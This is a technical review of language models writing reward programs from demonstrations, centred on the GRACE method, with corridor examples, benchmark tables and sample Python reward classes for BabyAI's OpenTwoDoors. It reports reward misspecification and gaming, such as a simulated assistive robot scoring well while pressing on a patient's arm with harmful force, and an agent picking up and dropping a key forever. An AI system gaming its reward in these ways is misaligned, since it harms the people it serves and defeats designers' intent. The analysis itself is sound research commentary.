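# Reward programs that language models write from demonstrations: where they match the examples and miss the intent

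## Background: inferring a reward from examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or operates a phone, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number computed at each step by a function that someone has to supply. Designing a good one is difficult. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% rated their own rewards sub-optimal.

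Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert (human or program) doing the task. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. More recently, language models have made it possible to infer the reward as a program. A model reads the demonstrations and writes executable code that takes a state or a trajectory and returns a number, and an agent then trains on that number. This reward program may fit every demonstration and still miss the intended objective, which is what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, including conditions that the demonstrations do not reveal. This is largely for mathematical reasons that predate language models.

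### A corridor with two doors

In a simple example, an agent moves along a grid one cell high and five cells long, with a red door at cell 1 and a blue door at cell 5. The *state* consists of the agent's cell and whether each door is open or shut. The available *actions* are to step left, to step right and to open the door at the present cell. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one attempt, with or without the actions. The expert starts in cell 3 with both doors shut, walks left, opens the red door, then walks to the other end and opens the blue one. The attempt ends there, after eight actions. The expert intends the red door to be opened before the blue one.

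The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If the reward is 1 on reaching a state with both doors open and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9, the expert's return is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. An agent that wastes two steps before doing the same gets about 0.35. J(π, r) denotes the expected return of policy π under reward r. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds r fixed and searches for the policy that maximizes J.

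IRL holds the expert's policy π_E fixed and looks for r. Its classical objective is

max over r of min over π of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ].

The inner minimum selects the policy that scores highest under a given reward, and the outer maximum selects the reward under which the expert compares best with that policy. The minimized bracket cannot exceed zero, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. The target is zero, which means that the expert does at least as well as any other policy under the chosen reward.

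### Many rewards, one behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes any expert optimal, because every policy earns nothing. Any other constant c also works when all attempts last the same number of steps H, because every policy then collects cH. In a task that ends on success, a positive constant favors policies that take longer to succeed, and zero is the only constant that fits every possible expert. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal, and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

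Useless constants are only part of the trouble. Reward shaping is extra reward for partial progress, which designers add to make a task easier to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and add to each step from s to s′ the amount

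γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate Φ(sₜ) is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure, both times with weight γᵗ. The first term vanishes if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, or if T grows without limit and Φ is bounded. The second depends only on the starting state, so the returns of all policies from that state shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

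In the corridor, let Φ be 1 while the red door is open and the blue one shut, and 0 otherwise. The shaping then adds 0.9 for opening the red door, subtracts 0.1 for each step of the walk across, and subtracts 1 for opening the blue door. The discounted sum of these terms is exactly zero. When the shaping is added to the reward for two open doors, both orders still have a return of 0.43. Someone reading the program might well conclude, wrongly, that it favours the expert's order, because it gives a bonus for opening the red door first.

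Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling by a positive factor may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) later characterised the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

More data of the same kind cannot settle which reward is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy leaves the reward undetermined. They also found that knowing the optimal policy under two different discount rates, or in two environments whose dynamics differ enough, would determine the reward up to a constant.

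Recent work takes the ambiguity as given and studies the whole set of candidate rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that the rewards consistent with an observed optimal policy are precisely those that satisfy a set of linear constraints computed from the environment and the policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this *feasible reward set* to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has an upper limit, ε, on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within their limit, so adding demonstrators never enlarges the set.

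Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if a new demonstrator spends a share α of its (discounted) time on state–action pairs that nobody visited before, and its ε is smaller than α divided by the number of pairs already visited. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew the correct use of a single portal. They measured how far the optimal behaviour fell short of the best return under the recovered reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled recordings, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

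The same thing happens in the corridor. Even a thousand recordings that start in cell 3 would not show whether the order of the doors matters, because either order takes eight actions. But a single recording from cell 4 is enough to rule out the reward for two open doors. In it, the expert walks away from the nearby blue door to open the red one first, which takes nine actions, while the reverse order takes seven. Under that reward, the expert would get 0.39 and a rival using the reverse order would get 0.48.

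A constant reward is still feasible, because it makes every demonstrator optimal, however many there are. Kim and colleagues therefore choose a reward from the feasible set that gives the widest gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy believed to be much worse, such as acting at random. Ng and Russell had suggested a similar heuristic in 2000. Some notion of bad behaviour has to come from outside the demonstrations, and that choice affects which behaviours the learned reward distinguishes.

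### When the reward has to remember

The corridor rewards so far depend only on the present state or on one step. Researchers call such rewards Markovian. A history-dependent reward also depends on earlier states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux et al., 2006) defines it as a function on finite sequences of states rather than single states. A stock example is Waterworld, which appears in *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023). It is a simulated space with coloured balls in which the agent must touch a red ball and then a green one.

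A reward for "A, then B" requires memory of whether A has happened. Suppose the doors in the corridor spring shut and the state contains only the agent's cell. An agent at the blue door that has already opened the red one is then in the same state as an agent that walked straight there, so a reward that depends only on the state and action must be the same for both when they open the blue door. To distinguish them, either the reward can depend on the whole trajectory, or the state can include one more bit that records whether the red door has been opened. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022) gives the general form of the second remedy, which is to pair the environment with an automaton that tracks progress through the task, making the reward on the combined state Markovian again. Reward machines, which are finite-state automata that give rewards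 on their transitions, use the same idea.

If doors stay open once opened, their flags show which opened first only while exactly one is open. During that time, a reward could penalize any state in which the blue door is open and the red one is shut. Once both are open, the flags are the same for either order, so a program that checks only the final flags can't tell which door opened first.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that tasks with non-Markovian rewards may be the norm in practice, since people tend to describe a task as a series of milestones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no exact Markovian reward. In one of its examples, there are two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that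 makes all three accepted policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so it makes the forbidden policy optimal too. The designer can avoid this by requiring only that the accepted policies score higher than the forbidden one.

### Rewards as programs

Most IRL methods of the last decade represent the reward as a neural network, which can fit complicated data but is hard to read. If the reward is code, an engineer can inspect it, test it and correct individual lines. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, add that a program can specify sub-goals, can base the reward on what the agent did earlier, and can be required to satisfy logical constraints. However, programs are poorly suited to raw images and sound, where the relevant features are hard to write down.

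In Zhou and Li's 2021 system, an engineer writes most of the reward program as a sketch, with the structure in place and some numbers missing, and an algorithm uses demonstrations to fill in the numbers. Their running example is Door-Key, a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The sketch lists events such as unlocking the door or dropping the key, with an unknown reward for each. If the reward for picking up the key exceeds the penalty for dropping it, the agent can pick it up and drop it forever and never go near the goal. (In the terms above, this is shaping that does not come from a potential.) Constraints such as "no event has a higher reward than reaching the goal" rule out some bad assignments. Among the rest, the algorithm searches for values under which a trained classifier cannot tell the highest-reward trajectories from the expert's.

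Ten demonstrations on an 8 × 8 grid were enough for Door-Key, and using only one did not change the speed of learning. Two IRL baselines with neural rewards stayed close to zero. The learned program also worked on a 16 × 16 grid. In the hardest task, a maze with locked and obstructed rooms, performance held with six demonstrations and fell sharply with fewer. These are good results for so little data, but the human had already decided which events count and what the program records about them, so the demonstrations only had to determine the reward values.

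Two years later, Eureka used a language model to write the reward function. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a one-sentence description of the task, and asked for a reward function in Python. Each round produced 16 candidates. The system trained an agent on each candidate that ran, scored the agent's behaviour with a true fitness function F, and returned the best candidate to the model with training statistics for another attempt. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, the final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka selected candidates by their F scores in every round, so it rejected a sensible-looking reward if another one trained a better agent.

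Ma and colleagues noted that F may itself miss what people want, and that in open-ended tasks it may not exist. Later evidence supports the first worry. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts 14 methods of this general kind into one framework. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters, two of the study's own authors, judged all nine unnatural. Their ratings are weak evidence on fine distinctions, but one failure in an assistive task was obvious. A simulated robot scored well at scratching an itch while pressing on the patient's arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

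Without the task description and F, the model isn't told that the red door comes first, and it has no score to identify a candidate that trains an agent to do the task in the reverse order. It has only the recordings, whatever bad behaviour someone can collect for contrast, and its prior sense of what people usually want. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) evolves a reward program from expert trajectories under these conditions. The search still needs a way to rank candidates, and the natural substitute for F is how well a candidate distinguishes the expert's states from the others.

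### Three tests of fidelity

*Separation accuracy* measures how well a reward scores expert states above negative states in a given dataset. Negative states are those labeled "should score low", and any state or trajectory with that label is a negative example. The test takes little compute because it needs no training, but it checks a reward only as thoroughly as the negative states allow.

*Policy success* is how often an agent trained on the reward completes the task, as judged by the true success test. Researchers can measure it on benchmarks, which have such a test, even if the method under study never sees the test. This measure is stricter but noisier, because an agent may fail under a perfect reward if the task is hard to explore, or succeed under a faulty one if the fault never affects its behavior.

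The third test is whether the reward agrees with the intended objective on behaviour that no one demonstrated. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) makes this precise by dividing all policies into those that are acceptable for the task and those that are not. A reward is *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. *Data alignment*, by contrast, requires only that the reward agree with the demonstrations. A finite set of demonstrations cannot by itself prove that a reward is task-aligned, but finding one unacceptable policy that scores at least as high as an acceptable one proves that it is not.

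One example is the version of the corridor where doors stay open, with a reward program that returns 1 when both doors are open and 0 otherwise. This reward is order-blind, meaning that it returns 1 once all sub-goals are reached, in any order. The expert states are those in which the recordings end, and the negatives are states that a randomly moving agent passed through without ever opening more than one door.

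| Attempt | In the dataset? | Return under the program | What the demonstrator wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door, then blue | Yes, as a demonstration | 0.43 | Success |
| Random wandering, at most one door open | Yes, as a negative example | 0 | Failure |
| Blue door, then red | No | 0.43 | Failure |

Separation accuracy is perfect, since every expert state scores 1 and every negative state scores 0. The third test fails on the last row. Adding the telling recording from cell 4 would not change separation accuracy, because that recording also ends with both doors open and the measure compares the scores of states, not how much each route earns.

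Checking whether the trained agent succeeds may not reveal the fault either. When the agent starts in cell 2, it is closer to the red door. Opening red and then blue takes seven actions, while the reverse order takes nine, so an agent that learns to maximise the return always opens the doors in the right order. But if it is trained from cell 4 on the same program, it opens the blue door first.

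## GRACE: evolving a reward program from expert trajectories

Sapora and colleagues released GRACE ("Generating Rewards As CodE") in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Evolving reward programs predates using language models to write them, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces evolutionary searches over symbolic reward programs back to 2010. Those searches altered programs with generic operators, whereas a language model can read a faulty program, look at the states it scored wrongly and write a correction. Eureka did something similar but ranked candidate programs with a true fitness function, while GRACE ranks them by how well they separate expert states from other states.

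### How the search works

The search starts from expert trajectories and trajectories from an agent that acts at random. The language model receives a random sample of the expert trajectories and writes a first batch of reward programs. The prompt specifies Python code that gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to all others, still works when positions and orientations change, and rewards intermediate progress.

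Each reward program is a Python class, and the training code creates a new instance of it at the start of every episode. The instance can store information between steps, such as whether the red door has been opened, so the reward can depend on earlier steps. GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order of events on a task with two doors, even though a program in this format can track that order.

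The model can also clean the expert data. It reads a trajectory with the agent's instruction and picks out the state or states that solve the task. Those become the positive examples, and all the other expert states become negatives, along with the random agent's states. A state halfway through a flawless demonstration can therefore be labelled as one that should score low.

Each generation of the search then has four steps:

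1. Compute a fitness f(r) for every program r in the population.
2. Draw parents at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(f(r)). This rule, called a softmax, favours fitter programs without excluding the others.
3. Ask the language model to rewrite each parent. The prompt contains the parent's source code, a random sample of states that it scored badly, and the reward it gave to each of them.
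4. Pool the old and new programs and keep the fittest.

Sapora and colleagues report using a population of 20 over 100 generations, which comes to 2,000 rewrites. They set a 25% chance of adding an expert trajectory to a prompt. The model can also write a debugging function, whose printed output goes into later prompts.

Two of the paper's examples from BabyAI, a grid world, illustrate what the rewriting achieves. The grid stores colours as integers, and the first version of one program mapped 3 to yellow. After ten iterations, the program mapped 3 to purple and 4 to yellow, and it could also recognise boxes. Another program first gave the full reward when the agent stood next to its target or the target disappeared from the grid. A later version required the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent.

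GRACE can also run an outer loop that trains an agent on the best program for a limited number of steps, adds the agent's trajectories to the negatives and searches again. It trains the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Sapora and colleagues used ten rounds of this loop for simulated robots and only one for BabyAI and phone tasks. With one round, the search finishes before the agent starts training, so the agent's mistakes can't affect the reward. If a program separates the data well but trains a poor agent, GRACE uses a different prompt to have the model reshape the reward.

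### The fitness formula

The fitness formula and the two baselines in the experiments come from adversarial imitation learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the first baseline, GAIL. In GAIL, a neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. At equilibrium, the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, so it outputs 0.5 in every case (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). GAIL therefore produces a policy, but its discriminator is useless as a reward for training another agent because it gives every state the same value.

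The second baseline, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), is designed to recover a reward as well. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the reward r into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / [ exp(r(s, a)) + π(a|s) ].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. D estimates the probability that the pair (s, a) came from the expert, and it is higher when r is higher or the learner is less likely to take a. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes. Substituting the formula for D reduces this to r(s, a) − log π(a|s), which is the reward plus a bonus for actions the learner rarely takes.

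GRACE uses the same construction, with the program's output r(s) as the reward:

f(r) = E over expert states of [ log D_r(s) ] + E over negative states of [ log(1 − D_r(s)) ],

where D_r(s) = exp(r(s)) / [ exp(r(s)) + π(a|s) ] and E denotes an average. The first term rises when the program scores expert states higher, and the second rises when it scores negative states lower.

In AIRL the learner keeps training as the reward changes, and r can serve as the reward once the policy has adapted to it, but no agent trains during GRACE's search. The formula for D_r(s) also has an action on only one side, and Sapora and colleagues don't specify which policy π refers to. If π is the policy of the agent that chose actions uniformly at random, it is a constant, and the fitness measures only how well the program classifies a fixed collection of states. Sapora and colleagues adopted the AIRL loss "to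 ensure transferable rewards", but under that reading the search lacks the interaction with a learner that makes AIRL more than a classifier.

For example, suppose a random agent in the corridor takes each of its three actions with probability 1/3. A program that gives 1 to every expert state and 0 to every negative state has a fitness of −0.116 − 1.386, or about −1.50. A program that gives 5 and −5 has a fitness of about −0.02. Both programs rank the states in the same order, and both may ignore which door opened first. The second has the higher fitness only because its rewards are further apart.

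Fitness under this definition can never exceed 0, because D lies between 0 and 1, where logarithms are never positive. Yet Sapora and colleagues report a fitness of 1.0, which they say means that all expert states scored higher than the negative states. This is separation accuracy, which they label "accuracy" in their graphs.

It isn't clear which of the two quantities guided the search, and the choice would affect how often each program becomes a parent. If the population contained only the two corridor programs, the softmax would pick the second one 81% of the time using the logarithmic fitness and 50% of the time using separation accuracy. With accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1, the best program would become a parent at most e (about 2.7) times as often as the worst. Most of the selection pressure would then have to come from the last step, which discards the weakest programs.

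### BabyAI: eight demonstrations per task

In BabyAI, an agent must carry out an instruction such as "go to the red ball" in a grid of rooms. Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three they designed. For each level, they collected about 500 expert trajectories from an optimal scripted bot and about 500 negative ones from a randomly initialised agent. The search had access to at most 16 of these, and the rest served as the test set. An episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as positive.

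With eight negative trajectories, average test accuracy was 0.59 for one expert trajectory, 0.70 for two, 0.81 for four and 1.00 for eight. The programs generalized to layouts the model had not seen. But the negative trajectories in the test set came from the same kind of random agent as those in the training set, so the test did not measure how well the programs detect new kinds of failure.

Sapora and colleagues then trained agents for ten million steps on each reward and measured policy success. For comparison, they trained agents with PPO on the true reward, which is given only on success. The table shows eight of the levels, and its final row is for a single reward that covers many tasks.

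| Level | True reward | GAIL (2,000 demonstrations) | GRACE (8 demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
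| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE matches or beats GAIL on all 20 levels, using 1/250 as many demonstrations. Mean success across the levels is 0.71 for GRACE, 0.68 for the true reward and 0.47 for GAIL. The results have no error bars, so small differences mean little.

On OpenDoorLoc, the learned reward beats the true one by 1.00 to 0.39, probably because the true reward gives no guidance until the agent first succeeds, whereas the generated programs often reward getting closer to the target. One of them gives 100 for success and 1/(1 + d) at a distance of d cells from the nearest target. Every successful state still scores far above every other state, so this shaping doesn't reduce separation accuracy. The OpenDoorLoc result is good evidence that the generated program is easier to learn from, but not that it captures the objective better than the true reward, which is correct by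 definition.

OpenMatchingDoor gives the opposite result. The instruction is to "open the door matching the key", so the agent has to find the key, note its colour and open the door of that colour. An agent trained on the true reward succeeds 79% of the time, so the task is learnable with the same agent and training budget. An agent trained on GRACE's program succeeds only 35% of the time, although Sapora and colleagues report a separation accuracy of 1.0 on all BabyAI tasks. The fault must lie in the program, but the study doesn't establish what it is. The program may reward opening the wrong door in situations that the random agent never reached, or its shaping may misdirect the agent.

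The three new levels matter because BabyAI's code is public, and a language model may have seen it in training. Only OpenMatchingDoor gives a useful comparison of policies, and there agents trained with GRACE's reward do much worse than agents trained with the true reward. On the other two levels, agents almost never succeed even with the true reward, so their success rates can't show whether a reward program is good. The evidence that GRACE trains successful agents on BabyAI therefore comes almost entirely from levels the model may have seen in training.

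The comparison with GAIL is also less even than the number of demonstrations suggests. GAIL's reward model was a small vision-language model that Sapora and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of the grid. GRACE's programs read an array in which integers encode each object's type and colour. They can tell a red ball from a grey one by comparing two integers, while GAIL has to learn the difference from pixels.

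Adversarial methods also tend to do badly when demonstrations are scarce. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) gave each method a few demonstrations of the target task and others from related tasks. GAIL averaged 35.9% success and a multi-task version of AIRL averaged 26.1%. The best baseline, at 40.7%, imitated the expert's actions without learning a reward. Sapora and colleagues didn't include such a baseline, so their results don't show whether inferring a reward was better than copying the expert.

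In the multi-task experiment, a single program had to cover many tasks and use the instruction to choose between them. It reached 0.92, close to the true reward's 0.95. The search added many new functions in the first ten generations and mostly reused existing ones after that. An engineer can therefore check a shared function once, and any correction applies to every task that uses it.

### Four simulated robots

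MuJoCo is a physics simulator with a standard set of robot-control tasks. This study uses Hopper (one leg), Walker (two), Ant (four) and Humanoid. Their demonstrations are long lists of numbers, with no objects or colours to recognise. The model wrote debugging functions that compared the expert and negative data one feature at a time, using means, percentiles and Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation).

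The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs, measured with the benchmark's own reward. The agents in the first column trained directly on that reward.

| Robot | True reward | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 ± 54 | 2056 ± 92 | 2028 ± 82 | 2143 ± 80 | 2106 ± 76 |
| Walker | 2675 ± 292 | 1982 ± 101 | 2108 ± 293 | 2072 ± 576 | 2229 ± 600 |
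| Ant | 6239 ± 237 | 5521 ± 674 | 4308 ± 306 | 5707 ± 210 | 6085 ± 804 |
| Humanoid | 6455 ± 302 | 6521 ± 337 | 6512 ± 291 | 5809 ± 106 | 5921 ± 301 |

GRACE performs about as well as GAIL on the first three robots, where the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. It clearly outperforms a baseline only on Ant, where it beats AIRL. On Humanoid, it reaches about 90% of the return that the true reward gives, while GAIL and AIRL match that return. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason over the long numerical arrays that describe the humanoid's state. Each task took about 2,000 model calls on average.

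The study doesn't report how many demonstrations GRACE used on these tasks, so it is hard to judge whether GRACE needs less data. The baselines had far more demonstrations than usual. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used ten per task and kept only every twentieth transition, which it describes as standard practice. The January 2026 revision by Sapora and colleagues adds results for GAIL with ten demonstrations. GAIL's return falls to 1902 on Hopper, 790 on Walker, 3871 on Ant and 4772 on Humanoid, below GRACE in every case. If GRACE also used about ten, this would be strong evidence in its favour.

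### Three clock tasks on a phone

The last experiment used recordings of people operating Android phones, taken from the public dataset AndroidControl. Sapora and colleagues chose 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, eight of pausing a stopwatch and eight of running one. They used 80% of these for the search and kept the rest for testing. The reward program reads Android's text description of the screen layout, and the language model also receives the screenshot.

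The programs again reached a separation accuracy of 1.0, but that is weak evidence here because the roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. A program could get a perfect score just by recognising the app, unless the cleaning step moved some of the clock app's screens to the negative side.

The trained agent's success rate adds little evidence about the quality of GRACE's rewards. Sapora and colleagues trained an agent based on a three-billion-parameter vision-language model for 200,000 steps, once with GRACE's rewards and once with the true reward. Averaged over the three tasks, success stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 with both. The agent could evidently do most of what was asked before this training and improved little with either reward, so a mediocre reward might have produced much the same curve.

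### What the model was told

Sapora and colleagues present GRACE as a way to recover a reward from demonstrations alone, without a task description. They report that they never gave the model the environment's source code or a description of it in their experiments. Their prompt templates have optional slots for both, and for a description of the state.

However, each program also receives a text string when an episode starts, and in the multi-task experiments this string contains the instruction. One BabyAI program stops with an error if the string doesn't name a target such as "the red ball", and the printed timer program extracts the requested duration from it. The prompt for cleaning the data also includes a request to consider the agent's instruction.

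Some input like the instruction is necessary when the target changes between episodes, because the same state may be a success in one episode and a failure in another. But it makes the inference problem easier, because the instruction already states much of the intended objective. Given pairs of sentences and trajectories, the model has to work out how the words correspond to the states, for instance which integer stands for a ball and where the agent has to stand to have "gone to" it. Learning this from eight examples per task is impressive, but it is a different problem from working out what an expert wants by watching them.

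Whether the model had the task instruction also affects how to interpret the failures. In SortColors, the instruction is to move the red ball to the right-hand room and the blue ball to the left-hand room, but some programs ignored where the balls ended up. If the model had that instruction when it wrote those programs, ambiguous demonstrations were not the cause, because the instruction stated the missing condition.

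Of the three benchmarks, MuJoCo comes closest to using demonstrations alone. It has no instructions, and the printed Hopper program refers to state features only by number. But later rounds of the search could also use trajectories from trained agents.

In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view that expert demonstrations are themselves privileged information about the task. They study environments where the agent has to discover what there is to do, such as one with a button hidden under a cover. A recording of an expert lifting the cover would reveal what the agent is supposed to discover. Their system therefore uses neither demonstrations nor task descriptions. Instead, a vision-language model compares videos of the trained agents and selects which reward programs to keep. This objection matters less for someone who already has recordings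 of the task.

### Older models and the lack of a rerun

Sapora and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On MuJoCo they also used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller open-weight model from 2025. The choice of model made little difference there, and Qwen3-Coder-30B had the higher average on three of the four robots. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026.

Newer models write this kind of code reliably when they know the task. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol wrote functions that check whether a simulated robot has completed a household task. The functions agreed with the official checks about 96% to 98% of the time on 900 attempts. The model worked from a prompt about the task, without demonstrations, so the result is better evidence of coding ability than of the ability to infer intent.

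No one appears to have published a rerun of GRACE with a newer model. Triantafyllidis and colleagues discuss GRACE as related work but don't use it as a baseline. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to improve the prompt of a vision-language model, which then scores behaviour directly instead of through a reward program.

A newer model would probably misread fewer integer codes and handle the humanoid's long arrays better. It might also be better at guessing which conditions people usually care about. But GRACE would still select programs by their scores on the same expert and negative states, so a reward that ignores order could score highest.

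## Two doors and two balls: rewards that miss order and place

Sapora and colleagues describe two tasks on which GRACE misinterpreted the expert's goal. On OpenTwoDoors, where the agent must open one door and then another, the language model "often" proposed a reward program that ignored the order. On SortColors, where the agent must move two balls into each other's rooms, GRACE "sometimes" returned a program that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The one-paragraph account, in an appendix, doesn't include failure rates, the number of runs or the faulty code. It is also unclear from the word "proposed" whether the search ever returned a program that ignored the order or only had one among its candidates.

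But the rules of the two levels are public, and they are enough to work out how programs like these could get a perfect score.

### What OpenTwoDoors requires

BabyAI is now part of Minigrid, a software package of grid worlds. The Farama Foundation's *Open Two Doors* documentation page describes the task as "Open door X, then open door Y". The doors face opposite directions, so an agent that sees only what is in front of it has to remember whether the door behind it is open. Sapora and colleagues made the whole grid visible, so their agents could always see which doors were open.

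According to the documentation, an episode ends when the agent "opens the door" or runs out of time. "The door" could mean either one, so it's unclear what happens if the agent opens door Y first. The source code is clearer. Facebook's *modeling long term future* repository, which contains an early copy of BabyAI, includes a checker that goes through the instruction one part at a time. It first tests only whether the agent is facing door X with that door open. Once that test passes, it applies the same test to door Y. Opening Y first therefore earns nothing, and the episode continues. Only a separate debugging version of the level ends the episode at that point.

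An agent that opens the doors in the wrong order can still succeed under this checker, which doesn't test when Y was opened. The agent can open Y, open X, then walk back to Y and face it. Sapora and colleagues used a 2025 release of Minigrid, whose checker may be stricter.

The early code also fixes the position of the doors. The agent starts at a random spot in the middle room of a three-by-three block of rooms. Door X is always in its left wall and door Y in its right wall, whatever their colours, and the grid has no other doors. The level is similar to the two-door corridor, with door colours that change between episodes. In the example below, the left door is red and the right door is blue, so the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one.

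### Three programs with a perfect score

An order-blind program is very short:

```python
class OrderBlind:
    def reward_fn(self, state):
        return float(is_open(state, "red") and is_open(state, "blue"))
```

The function `is_open` reads a door's status from the array that describes the grid, where 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. An order-aware program also has to store which door opened first:

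```python
class OrderAware:
    def __init__(self):
        self.first = None

    def reward_fn(self, state):
        red, blue = is_open(state, "red"), is_open(state, "blue")
        if self.first is None and red != blue:
            self.first = "red" if red else "blue"
        return float(red and blue and self.first == "red")
```

There is also a way to get most of the order right without any memory. An agent opens a door from the cell in front of it. After the correct order it is therefore facing the blue door, and after the reverse order it is facing the red one. A program can check this:

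```python
class FacingBlue:
    def reward_fn(self, state):
        return float(is_open(state, "red") and is_open(state, "blue")
                     and is_facing(state, "blue"))
```

The table shows what each program gives for the last state of four attempts, when it has run through the attempt from the start.

| Attempt | Last state | In the dataset? | OrderBlind | OrderAware | FacingBlue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
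| Red, then blue | Both open, agent facing blue | Yes, as a demonstration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random wandering | At most one door open | Yes, as a negative example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, then red | Both open, agent facing red | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, then red, then back to blue | Both open, agent facing blue | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three programs have a separation accuracy of 1.0 on the eight expert final states and the random agent's states. For each state in the dataset, all three assign the same reward, so they have the same fitness and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

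OrderBlind is the easiest of the three to write. In a grid with only two doors, it's enough to test that every door is open, so the program doesn't need the colours. An order-aware program has to identify which door comes first, either from the instruction or from the fact that the expert always starts on the left. This may be why the model so often left the order out, although Sapora and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

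The last row of the table shows a limit of FacingBlue. The early BabyAI checker would count that attempt as a success, but a demonstrator who wanted the blue door to stay shut until the red one was open would not. The final state can be identical to an expert's, including the agent's cell and direction, so only a history-dependent reward can distinguish the two attempts.

### Where the order gets lost

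GRACE's program format is not the obstacle. OrderAware needs only one stored variable, which the format allows.

OrderAware has to receive the states in sequence, though. If GRACE created a new instance and gave it only the expert's last state, both doors would be open and the instance would have no record of which opened first, so it would give the expert 0. The search would then discard the correct program and keep the order-blind one. The fitness formula averages over single states, which is compatible with scoring this way. But Sapora and colleagues' prompt for rewriting a program lists the reward at every step of a trajectory, which suggests that the programs ran through whole trajectories in order.

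The labels are a bigger problem. Only the last state of each demonstration counts as positive, and by then both doors are open. The earlier states, with red open and blue shut, would show the order, but they have no positive label. They even counted as negatives if GRACE's general rule for cleaning the data applied here. In the last state, only the agent's position and direction still indicate the order. FacingBlue uses them, but no example in the dataset penalises a program that ignores them.

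Labelling whole trajectories instead of final states would not fix this on its own, because OrderBlind would still reward every demonstration and none of the random wandering. The order can affect the score only if the negatives include an attempt that opens both doors in the wrong order.

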